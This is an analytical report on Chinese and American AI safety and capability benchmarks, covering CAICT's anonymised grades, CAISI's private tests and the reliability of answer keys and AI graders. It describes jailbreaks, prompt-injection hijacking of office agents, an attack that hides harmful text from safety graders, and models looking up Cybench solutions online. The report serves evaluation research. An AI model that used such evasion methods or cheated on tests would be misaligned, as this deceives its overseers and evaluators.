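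The rounds also vary too much for outsiders to follow progress easily. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, and Ding concluded that the benchmark had narrowed since its launch. He later withdrew that judgement in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), because he had missed the tests of coding models. Most readers have little chance of getting a complete picture if a specialist who follows CAICT closely can miss a whole branch of its testing.

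### The coding models

In July 2025, CAICT assessed 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. It rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. The full results appeared on 24 November in a 58-page report on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the safety organisation Concordia AI.

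Some of the tests measured malfunctions, such as faulty code, while others measured misuse, such as writing malware. A medium grade could therefore mean that a model writes unreliable code or that it helps with malicious requests, and a company would need to handle these two problems very differently.

The models did poorly on the misuse tests. When asking for code in ordinary language, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced attacks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious use.

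Such averages can hide large differences between models. The average would be about 53% if eight of the 15 models had always resisted and the other seven never had, or if every model had resisted about 53% of the time. In the first case, a software company could solve the problem by choosing one of the eight, but in the second it would need extra protection whichever model it chose.

The counts of risk grades don't help much with that choice, because the grades could be assigned to the 15 models in 300,300 ways. A reader can deduce that at least three Qwen models were medium risk, because only six models received any other grade. But the two high-risk models could be any of 105 pairs. ChinAI reports separate test results for those two, and describes most of the results in CAICT's report as anonymised.

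The 2026 round is broader, covering AI smartphones, platforms for developing models and automated security testing by AI agents as well as coding models. CAICT invited companies to register and scheduled the tests for June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. Customers can see from a certificate who passed, but it is much less useful for checking a result than a named score with the model version and settings.

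### The case for anonymity

Companies choose whether to enter the benchmark. It is separate from the content assessments they must pass before a public launch, and from the national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*. If CAICT published every score with a name, companies that expected to do badly could choose not to enter. The average would then rise without any model having improved, and CAICT would have no results for the models that most needed attention.

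Anonymity also makes sense while a test is new. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released a trial version of its chatbot safety test in Simplified Chinese. MLCommons explains in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that it anonymised the scores because the benchmark was still under development. A company could lose customers over a mistaken grade, and early graders make many mistakes. This reason gets weaker with time, however, and CAICT has been publishing results since April 2024.

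For the coding models, anonymity probably hurts ordinary businesses more than it hurts attackers. Naming the weakest models might also help attackers choose a target, but they can test a downloadable model themselves, while a business that installs one may never test it for misuse.

The argument from voluntary participation is also weak for those models, because all 15 were open source and CAICT could have downloaded and tested them without their makers' agreement. CAICT may still have wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, which is an understandable reason for discretion but is unrelated to protecting the test. It depends on industry partners to build the benchmark, and it thanks Alibaba, among other organisations, for supporting its January 2026 report.

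Anonymous reporting also lets companies advertise good scores and keep quiet about bad ones. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites a March 2024 article, with "Highest Level!" in its headline, about Baidu passing a different CAICT assessment. If only companies with good scores announce them, the public sees a flattering selection even though CAICT's own figures are complete.

### Open benchmarks in Beijing and Shanghai

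Other state-linked institutes in China publish much more. Beijing-AISI released its ForesightSafety Bench on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, in February 2026. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe 94 types of risk, from privacy violations and hate speech to AI systems that copy themselves or resist human control. They tested 22 models from Chinese and American developers, first with plain requests and then with five kinds of attack.

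They also published the results by name, ranking 18 models. Anthropic's Claude models did best overall, followed closely by the DeepSeek and GPT families. Meta's Llama models looked safe when asked directly, but attacks raised their rate of harmful answers at least several-fold. Anyone can check this by running Llama with and without the attacks. The ranking is relative, so a high place doesn't mean a model is safe. Nearly all the models did much worse on newer kinds of risk than on familiar ones such as hate speech.

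Naming the models also makes it easier for outsiders to question explanations of the results. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, did worse than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that better reasoning can make a model less safe. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, since the two may differ in other ways, but sceptics know which models to compare. Outsiders can't make such a comparison from CAICT's grades because the models are anonymous.

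This openness raises the risk of contamination. CAICT's bank is better protected because its questions are hidden, so publishing the names beside the scores would not weaken that protection.

Shanghai AI Lab has also published several safety benchmarks. SALAD-Bench covers toxic content, manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, while Flames, developed with Fudan University, tests whether Chinese-language models follow human values. The lab and its partners considered existing hacking tests too easy or artificial, so for PACEbench they built simulated networks with several machines and real defences. The seven models they tested in 2025 carried out some simple attacks but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past the defences. These results are too old to describe current models.

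Public benchmarks can also fall out of use. When Ding checked in mid-2025, the GitHub page for Flames had not changed since December 2023 and the lab's leaderboard still showed results from that time, while CAICT was publishing new results every quarter. Developers can run some public benchmarks without waiting for CAICT, but their scores can't replace CAICT's. CAICT acknowledges that results from different institutions are hard to compare because the industry hasn't agreed on test methods, data standards or ways of measuring safety.

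## United States: private benchmarks in CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI, the American centre, names each model beside its score in its reports on Chinese AI, which CAICT rarely does. It also gives the model versions and most of its settings. But it withholds some of the test material. In May 2026 it found that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind, a finding that depends heavily on three tests that outsiders can't rerun exactly as CAISI ran them.

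### The reports since 2025

CAISI published the first report in the series in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with academic institutions and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common jailbreak (an attack that gets a model past its refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

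In December, CAISI released a short page on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, with scores on eight benchmarks. It called the model the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, but didn't say how many months it was behind American models. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) covered an open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The series continued two weeks later with the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed by the item on GLM-5.3.

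### What outsiders know about each test

The 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 use both public and hidden tests. CVE-Bench is also in the table below because older models' scores on it still help set CAISI's scale.

| Test | Status | What CAISI has described |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, FrontierScience | Public | Source, subjects and type of question |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 489 problems from 12 code repositories |
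| OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 | Public | 30, 55 and 58 high-school competition problems |
| ExploitBench | Public | 41 browser flaws and 16 grading milestones |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 285 challenges from a public archive, but not which ones |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | Owner and scoring method |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Partly private | A selection of public tasks, plus private ones |
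| PortBench | Private | Type of task and scoring method |
| HijackEval | Private | Scenario, attack routes and number of public attacks |
| Cyber safeguards | Private | 30 requests, their topics and the grading |
| Biology safeguards | Private | Subject and what the grading measures |

PortBench is the only fully private capability test that CAISI gave V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The model has to rewrite a command-line tool, a program run by typing commands, in another programming language. In May, CAISI said it planned to release an in-depth description, but its July report still describes PortBench in two sentences. The report adds that the score is the maximum percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes, but it doesn't give the number of tools, the languages or a sample task. Readers can't tell whether "maximum" means the best of several attempts.

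ARC-AGI-2 is the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning. CAISI used the test's semi-private set, which it described as "held-out and uncontaminated". A semi-private set can be uncontaminated if nobody has trained a model on its tasks, but CAISI can hardly be certain of that. The foundation can also run the set, so the American government isn't alone in being able to check the results. But CAISI averages scores over tasks, which differs from the foundation's official method, so outsiders can't directly compare the two sets of figures.

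Commentators have often misunderstood the status of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. In the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter called ollin grouped it with PortBench as a test internal to CAISI. Ollin wrote that, on a charitable reading, DeepSeek had tuned its model well for public tests and the model was weaker on hidden ones. On a less charitable reading, the US government had found that American models did best on tests that only it could run.

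The challenges are public. CAISI labels the benchmark public in its July report, and had left it off its list of held-out tests in May. The challenges come from an archive on pwn.college, a cybersecurity teaching platform at Arizona State University (CAISI calls the platform "pwn.challenge"). pwn.college's *CTF Archive* describes the collection as open source and links to the files. Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2025), in their paper *CTF Archive*, put its size at more than 650 challenges. CAISI used 285 challenges but doesn't list them in either report, so a researcher can run the entire archive to see whether American models are far ahead, but can't reproduce CAISI's exact score for any model.

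Developers can also train on the archive. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 of the archive's challenges into a practice environment for AI agents. They trained Qwen3 models on 486 successful attempts, and the models' scores on three other hacking tests rose by up to 11.6 percentage points. They also found published write-ups that matched 150 of the challenges, so a model may have read how to solve some of them.

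Because the archive was open, Zhuo and colleagues were also able to find four errors in it while building the environment, and they reported these to its maintainers. Outsiders cannot check PortBench for errors in this way.

### Hijacking and refusal tests

In the July report, CAISI discloses the least about its tests of security and safeguards. In one of these tests, HijackEval, an AI agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers plant malicious instructions in this material and check whether the agent follows them. For each model, CAISI used a separate set of examples to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks before calculating the score. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

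A perfect result against known attacks is weak evidence that a model is secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. CAISI's automated attacks are therefore the more informative half of HijackEval, but they covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

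The cyber safeguards test has 30 clearly malicious requests, such as planning an attack or evading common defences. CAISI sends each request on its own and then with a jailbreak, choosing the most effective of 30 public ones for each model. AI graders decide whether the model complied fully, and a rubric for each question counts the relevant keywords in the reply. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. Its answers also tended to become less detailed under a jailbreak, which a count of refusals alone would not show.

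CAISI describes the biology test only as "select sensitive biological queries" and doesn't say how many there were, so readers can't judge how much a difference between two models means. GLM-5.2 answered more of the queries than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models. The graders assessed compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a fluent answer full of mistakes would count as heavily against a model as one that could help someone grow a pathogen.

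CAISI also studied refusals with a public test, ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 tasks. The 30-request test alone would therefore give too favourable an impression of GLM-5.2's safeguards, because a model can refuse a crude request for malware and still carry out technical work that would help an attacker.

### From test scores to "8 months"

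To combine the capability tests into one number, CAISI borrows a method from exam research called item response theory. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. This lets it compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap enough. The chart for V4 Pro draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, although V4 Pro was tested on only nine of the benchmarks.

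CAISI then converts ability into points on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. Under CAISI's statistical model, that 460-point lead makes GPT-5.5's odds on any given task about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and a 99% chance of solving one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time.

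This method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither ability. CAISI chose the method because it predicts results well and is easier for readers to follow than more complicated versions. The formula is meant for tasks that a model either solves or fails, but PortBench gives partial scores, and CAISI doesn't explain how it accounts for them.

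The weighting also affects the size of the gap. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. V4 Pro took nine tests, with only one each in cyber and abstract reasoning. If the weights apply to those nine, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth. Together these three make up half the total, compared with a third if every test counted equally. By simple averages, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 14 percentage points if each test has equal weight and by 20 if each domain does. CAISI's rule is reasonable, because otherwise the three mathematics tests would count for a third of the result.

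The last step turns ability into time. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It also plotted ability against release date and drew a straight trend line for each country, using only models that beat all previous ones from that country. Suppose the American line is θ = a + bt, where t is the date. The line reaches a Chinese model's ability θ at the date (θ − a)/b, so a Chinese model released at date T has a lag of

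L = T − (θ − a)/b

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag far more than CAISI's stated margin of error suggests. GPT-5 scored about 800 points, roughly the same as V4 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about six months after GPT-5, scored 999, a gain of about 33 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, is equivalent to slightly less than a month. If V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6, the lag would have been about two months, the same lag that DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied.

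For GLM-5.2, CAISI named the closest American models but didn't state a lag. Counting from those models' release dates gives a lag of about six months overall and four for hacking. CAISI had changed the tests since V4 Pro, so this doesn't prove that China had caught up by two months. In July it dropped ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench.

### Where V4 Pro fell behind

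CAISI's results for V4 Pro, given as percentages, fall into two groups. The first six tests in the table are public and cover software, science and mathematics. CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, to compare costs.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 7 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 5 |
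| GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 0 |
| SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 3 |
| PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 | 33 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4 points on the first six tests and 35 on the last three. V4 Pro averages slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the first group but 16 points lower on the second.

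The comparison with GPT-5 depends even more on the second group. CAISI's May table has no scores for GPT-5, but its December page on Kimi K2 Thinking includes GPT-5's results on four of the same tests. V4 Pro beat it on all four, by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 3 to 5 on GPQA, SMT and OTIS-AIME. CAISI may have changed its set-up in between, so the exact margins are uncertain. Still, V4 Pro only tied with GPT-5 overall, so it almost certainly did worse on some of the other tests, most likely the three in the second group.

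The last score in the table, V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, is an estimate, because CAISI tested V4 Pro on only part of the benchmark. CAISI used the item response model to estimate the difficulty of the missing challenges from other models' results, and then to predict V4 Pro's chance of solving each one. This works only if roughly the same challenges are difficult for V4 Pro as for other models. The July report still used the estimated score.

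Contamination could explain the split, since developers can't train on hidden questions, but the evidence is mixed. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models in general lag by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. But V4 Pro's largest deficit is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges anyone can download. If training on public tests had raised its other scores, it would probably have raised that one too.

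Other public hacking tests also show large gaps. On ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. CAISI gave no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro, so this is only indirect evidence about that model. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same test, but a difference of under 3 points doesn't affect the conclusion.

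The pattern already existed in December 2025. GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%. Kimi scored slightly higher on SMT, a mathematics test.

CAISI searched its Cybench records for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done so. It found none for the other models it checked, including two from DeepSeek. Even if all three of GPT-5's cases had occurred in a single run of 40 challenges, they would account for only 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead. American models may also have seen more of the public challenges during training, but the published scores can't show whether they did.

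A second possible explanation is saturation, because a test on which every model scores close to 100% has no room for a large gap. Comparing the models' odds provides a check. GPT-5.5's odds on CTF-Archive-Diamond were about five times V4 Pro's. With the same ratio of odds on the three mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 would lead by 2 or 3 points, which is close to the actual results. On GPQA-Diamond it would lead by 8 points, and it led by 6. Saturation can therefore explain four of the six small gaps.

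It can't explain the results on the other two, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience. With the same advantage in odds, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 94% on both, roughly 20 points more than V4 Pro. It scored 81% and 79%. Mythos Preview later scored 89.6% and 83%, so both tests still had questions that a model could solve but GPT-5.5 had missed. Contamination is a reasonable suspicion for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned partly for that reason.

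The results for GPT-5.4 mini make that suspicion less specific to Chinese models. It scored within a point of V4 Pro on both of these tests, and it also did badly on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. If contamination produced V4 Pro's uneven results, it probably affected OpenAI's small model too. A simpler explanation is that the tests demand different abilities. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond require long sequences of actions in which one mistake can ruin the attempt, and the largest American models may be particularly good at that. This doesn't explain the results on ARC-AGI-2, for which GPT-5.4 mini has no score.

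The choice of tasks therefore seems to matter most, although contamination may have contributed. PortBench, the one fully private test, matters less than the dispute over secrecy would suggest. Without it, GPT-5.5's average lead, with domains weighted equally, falls from 20 points to 17. Without ARC-AGI-2 as well, it falls to 13. GPT-5.5 thus keeps a clear lead on public material, though these are simple averages, and recalculating the lag in months would require the results for each task. It is much harder to tell how far V4 Pro was behind Opus 4.6, because the public tests in the table favour different models and the CTF-Archive-Diamond score is an estimate.

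### What critics dispute and what CAISI can show

Some critics reject private tests altogether. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford attacked CAISI's first report for using "secret benchmarks" that nobody else could reproduce or verify, and called the result "advocacy research". Hartford makes AI models without the usual refusals and openly advocates for open-weight models. The complaint about verification is fair for the private tests in that report. Hartford also complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the four American models in the report was gpt-oss, which is open-weight.

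Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, criticized the V4 Pro result more precisely, tracing the large gap to the same three tests. CAISI had run only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench was private, and the ARC-AGI-2 scores used a different method from the public rankings. They noted that an index by the research group Epoch AI put the gap at three to seven months. Brand thinks open models are closer to the American frontier than Lambert does, but both consider the benchmarks imperfect.

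They also objected to the software around the models. CAISI gave each model a simple agent program and a fixed budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Developers train their models to work with more elaborate programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert pointed out that simple set-ups can make moving an application to another programming language look impossible, even though someone had already moved Bun, a large programming tool, from Zig to Rust with a million lines of changes. A better set-up might raise V4 Pro's score on PortBench, but it might also raise GPT-5.5's, so we can't tell from this objection whether the reported gap between them is too large or too small.

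CAISI's main defence against the charge of picking favourable tests is that it committed to its suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks by their results. If so, it couldn't have added PortBench after seeing V4 Pro do badly on it, but the suite could still have favoured American models from the start, since CAISI already knew from earlier reports that Chinese models were weaker at hacking and software work. CAISI's page also has no dated copy of the plan for readers to check.

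One of CAISI's charts weakens this defence somewhat. It sets the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI may have fixed the suite beforehand, but it chose which of the suite's benchmarks to show in this chart by their results. Readers can correct for this selection by checking the full table on the same page.

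CAISI also repeated some of the developers' own measurements to check that it was running the models properly. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond and Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. This is good evidence that the models were installed correctly. But these are question-and-answer tests, while much of the disputed gap comes from tests in which models act as agents. A model could match its developer's GPQA-Diamond score and still be at a disadvantage in CAISI's agent program.

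CAISI appears to have tried to treat the Chinese models fairly. It reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a result favorable to DeepSeek. It also used the settings that the models' developers recommended. For its GLM-5.2 report, it ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That difference shows that a change in wording can affect scores on some tests by more than the gap between leading models.

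Repeating the public tests would also be harder for an outsider because CAISI ran the July report's capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without their filters and classifiers. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place. GPT-5.5's July scores match those in the May table to within rounding, so CAISI probably used the same version in May.

Ordinary customers can't switch these safeguards off. If they run GPT-5.5 on a hacking test, a filter may block some of the work, which would lower its score and make the gap to V4 Pro look smaller. A smaller gap wouldn't mean that CAISI had made a mistake, because it also ran the Chinese models without such filters. A business choosing between the products on sale would need results with the filters on.

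Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's public tests of them, except those using its unpublished selection from the archive. Repeating the public tests on the American models requires special access from the companies. For the refusal and hijacking tests, CAISI used the American models with the safeguards that customers get, so outsiders can test the same versions but have to write their own questions.

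## Errors that outsiders cannot find in a hidden test

A wrong answer key lowers a model's score just as a hard question does, so people who can't read a hidden test can't tell which caused a low score. Auditors can check the answer keys of public tests, and their recent findings give some idea of how many errors hidden tests may contain.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a public set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. CAISI still uses older models' scores on it to help set the scale for comparing American and Chinese models. A team at Alibaba audited the set (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, *HLE-Verified*, 2026). Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts then weighed the evidence, and two groups independently proposed repairs. In one chemistry question,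 the molecular masses were wrong and the equations had no solution.

The team judged only 668 questions to be sound as released, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the other 689. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these counts don't mean that three quarters of the answer keys were wrong. Judging from the published scores, the team appears to have changed the question or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only items.

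GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% after the repairs. Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place, but its lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. On the repaired items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% and moved from third place to first. A hidden test could therefore rank the leading models wrongly if most of its items were faulty. If a quarter were faulty, the ranking might be right but the gaps between scores wrong.

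Alibaba has an interest in the result because it makes the Qwen models, but four of the six other models gained more than its Qwen3-Max. A bigger concern is that the auditors used AI answers as evidence, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Anyone who suspects this can compare the old and new keys.

### Faulty grading in programming tests

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from a real software project, then runs test programs on the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138.

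The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The auditors looked only at tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full set, but the true share may be higher because the other 362 tasks may have faults too.

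If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve fairly, no model could score above about 84% without guessing the missing details or having memorized them. CAISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 89.6%. The comparison is rough, because CAISI uses 489 of the tasks and appears to give partial credit. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the model supplied a parameter that the tests required and that it had memorized from the project's release notes. Faulty tasks can therefore raise the scores of contaminated models, because a model trained on the original fix can supply details that the task leaves out.

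OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731). Engineers working in groups of five put the number at 249 (34.1%).

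By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, higher than the share of sound tasks by either count. This is partly because some of the broken tasks are too lenient. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that could pass an incomplete fix. A hidden test may therefore overstate a model's ability as easily as understate it. OpenAI's figures don't cover the SWE-bench Pro tasks that come from private code.

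The hidden test cases in CAISI's PortBench may be fairer than those in SWE-bench, because the model gets the original program, which shows how the new version should behave. But outsiders cannot check whether the hidden cases are fairer.

The widest audit of AI benchmarks suggests that safety tests have more faults than most. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent compared each task's instructions with its software environment and grading rules, looking for contradictions and omissions. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks overall, 13.2% of those in mathematics and 42.2% of those in safety and alignment. In safety tests, most of the problems were in the grading.

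These percentages are probably somewhat too high. When human reviewers checked a sample of 56 major faults the agent had reported, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. But the agent also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents at the command line, had independently fixed 21 problems, and the agent clearly identified 14 of them. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6% and changed the order of some models. The higher scores alone are weak evidence that those tasks were faulty, since removing hard but fair tasks would also raise scores.

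### When the grader is an AI model

A safety test can produce thousands of replies, so institutes often use AI models to grade them. The British institute checks its grader against human experts, but in its July report, CAISI doesn't name its grading models or say how often they agree with people.

AI safety graders can agree poorly with human judgements. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time. The sample was unusually difficult because people labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful. The graders would do better on an ordinary mix with many plain refusals. But they were sometimes almost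 unanimous and still wrong, so using several graders is not a reliable remedy.

Changing the grader can greatly change a model's reported violation rate. For *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues collected 37,660 replies from four Chinese models to plain and disguised requests in Chinese. Three AI models labelled each reply, a fourth reviewed the disagreements, and three human experts checked samples. By these labels, about 20% of the replies to disguised requests were unsafe. The table shows how seven other graders did on those replies. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the violation rate each grader would report.

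| Grader | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard, borderline replies counted as safe | 45% | 7% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, borderline replies counted as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 24% |
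| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

YuFeng-XGuard flagged 23% of the replies as unsafe, close to the correct 20%, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed more than a third of the unsafe replies, and 44% of the replies it flagged were safe.

If a grader's error rates are known, readers can correct for them. Let p be the true violation rate, r the share of unsafe replies that the grader catches and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

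v = rp + f(1 − p)

and the true rate is therefore

p = (v − f) / (r − f)

Suppose an institute reports a violation rate of 12%. If the classifier that scored the responses had Llama Guard 4's error rates, the true rate would be about 11%. With WildGuard's error rates, it would be about 44%. An outsider who doesn't know the classifier's error rates on the hidden test can't choose between these figures, and error rates measured on another test may not apply.

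The error rates also depend on the attack. The most effective attack in Yang and colleagues' test hid a harmful answer in the first characters of separate pieces of text. It produced unsafe replies 91% of the time, on average, but no grader caught more than 26% of those replies. A test marked by any of these graders would make the attack look mostly unsuccessful.

The instructions given to the grader can also change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and had one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use each set to mark the same replies. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some sets of instructions and less safe under others.

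Most of this variation came from requests about copyright, where the average rate moved by 39.6 points. It moved by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological topics and 3.5 for cybercrime. The wording may therefore matter less in tests of the dangers that CAISI studies than in a broad safety test like CAICT's. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which instructions gave the most accurate results.

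A model's tone can also mislead a grader. *Safer or Luckier?*, by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, tested 11 AI graders and found that biases, including sensitivity to apologetic wording, could distort their verdicts on which source was safer. A developer might improve a model's score just by training it to apologise more.

### What a perfect score on 30 questions can show

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when the grader makes no mistakes. CAISI's private cyber safeguards test has 30 requests. Suppose a model refuses all of them. If its true rate of compliance is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

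(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A model that refuses all 30 test requests could still comply with up to about 9.5% of such requests in general. If its true compliance rate were higher, it would refuse all 30 less than 5% of the time. If the model complies with one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%. A model that complies with 1% of requests would get a perfect score 74% of the time, and bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 refusals in a row.

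Comparisons between models are uncertain too. If one model refuses all 30 requests, another must comply with at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test.

The choice of attack can also distort the results of a small test. CAISI picks the most effective jailbreak for each model, but its description of the cyber test, unlike that of HijackEval, doesn't mention using separate examples to make that choice. If it chose and scored the jailbreaks on the same 30 requests, the reported success rate would be partly due to luck. If 30 public jailbreaks each worked 5% of the time, independently of one another, the best would appear to work about 14% of the time. Real jailbreaks often succeed on the same requests, so the inflation would probably be smaller.

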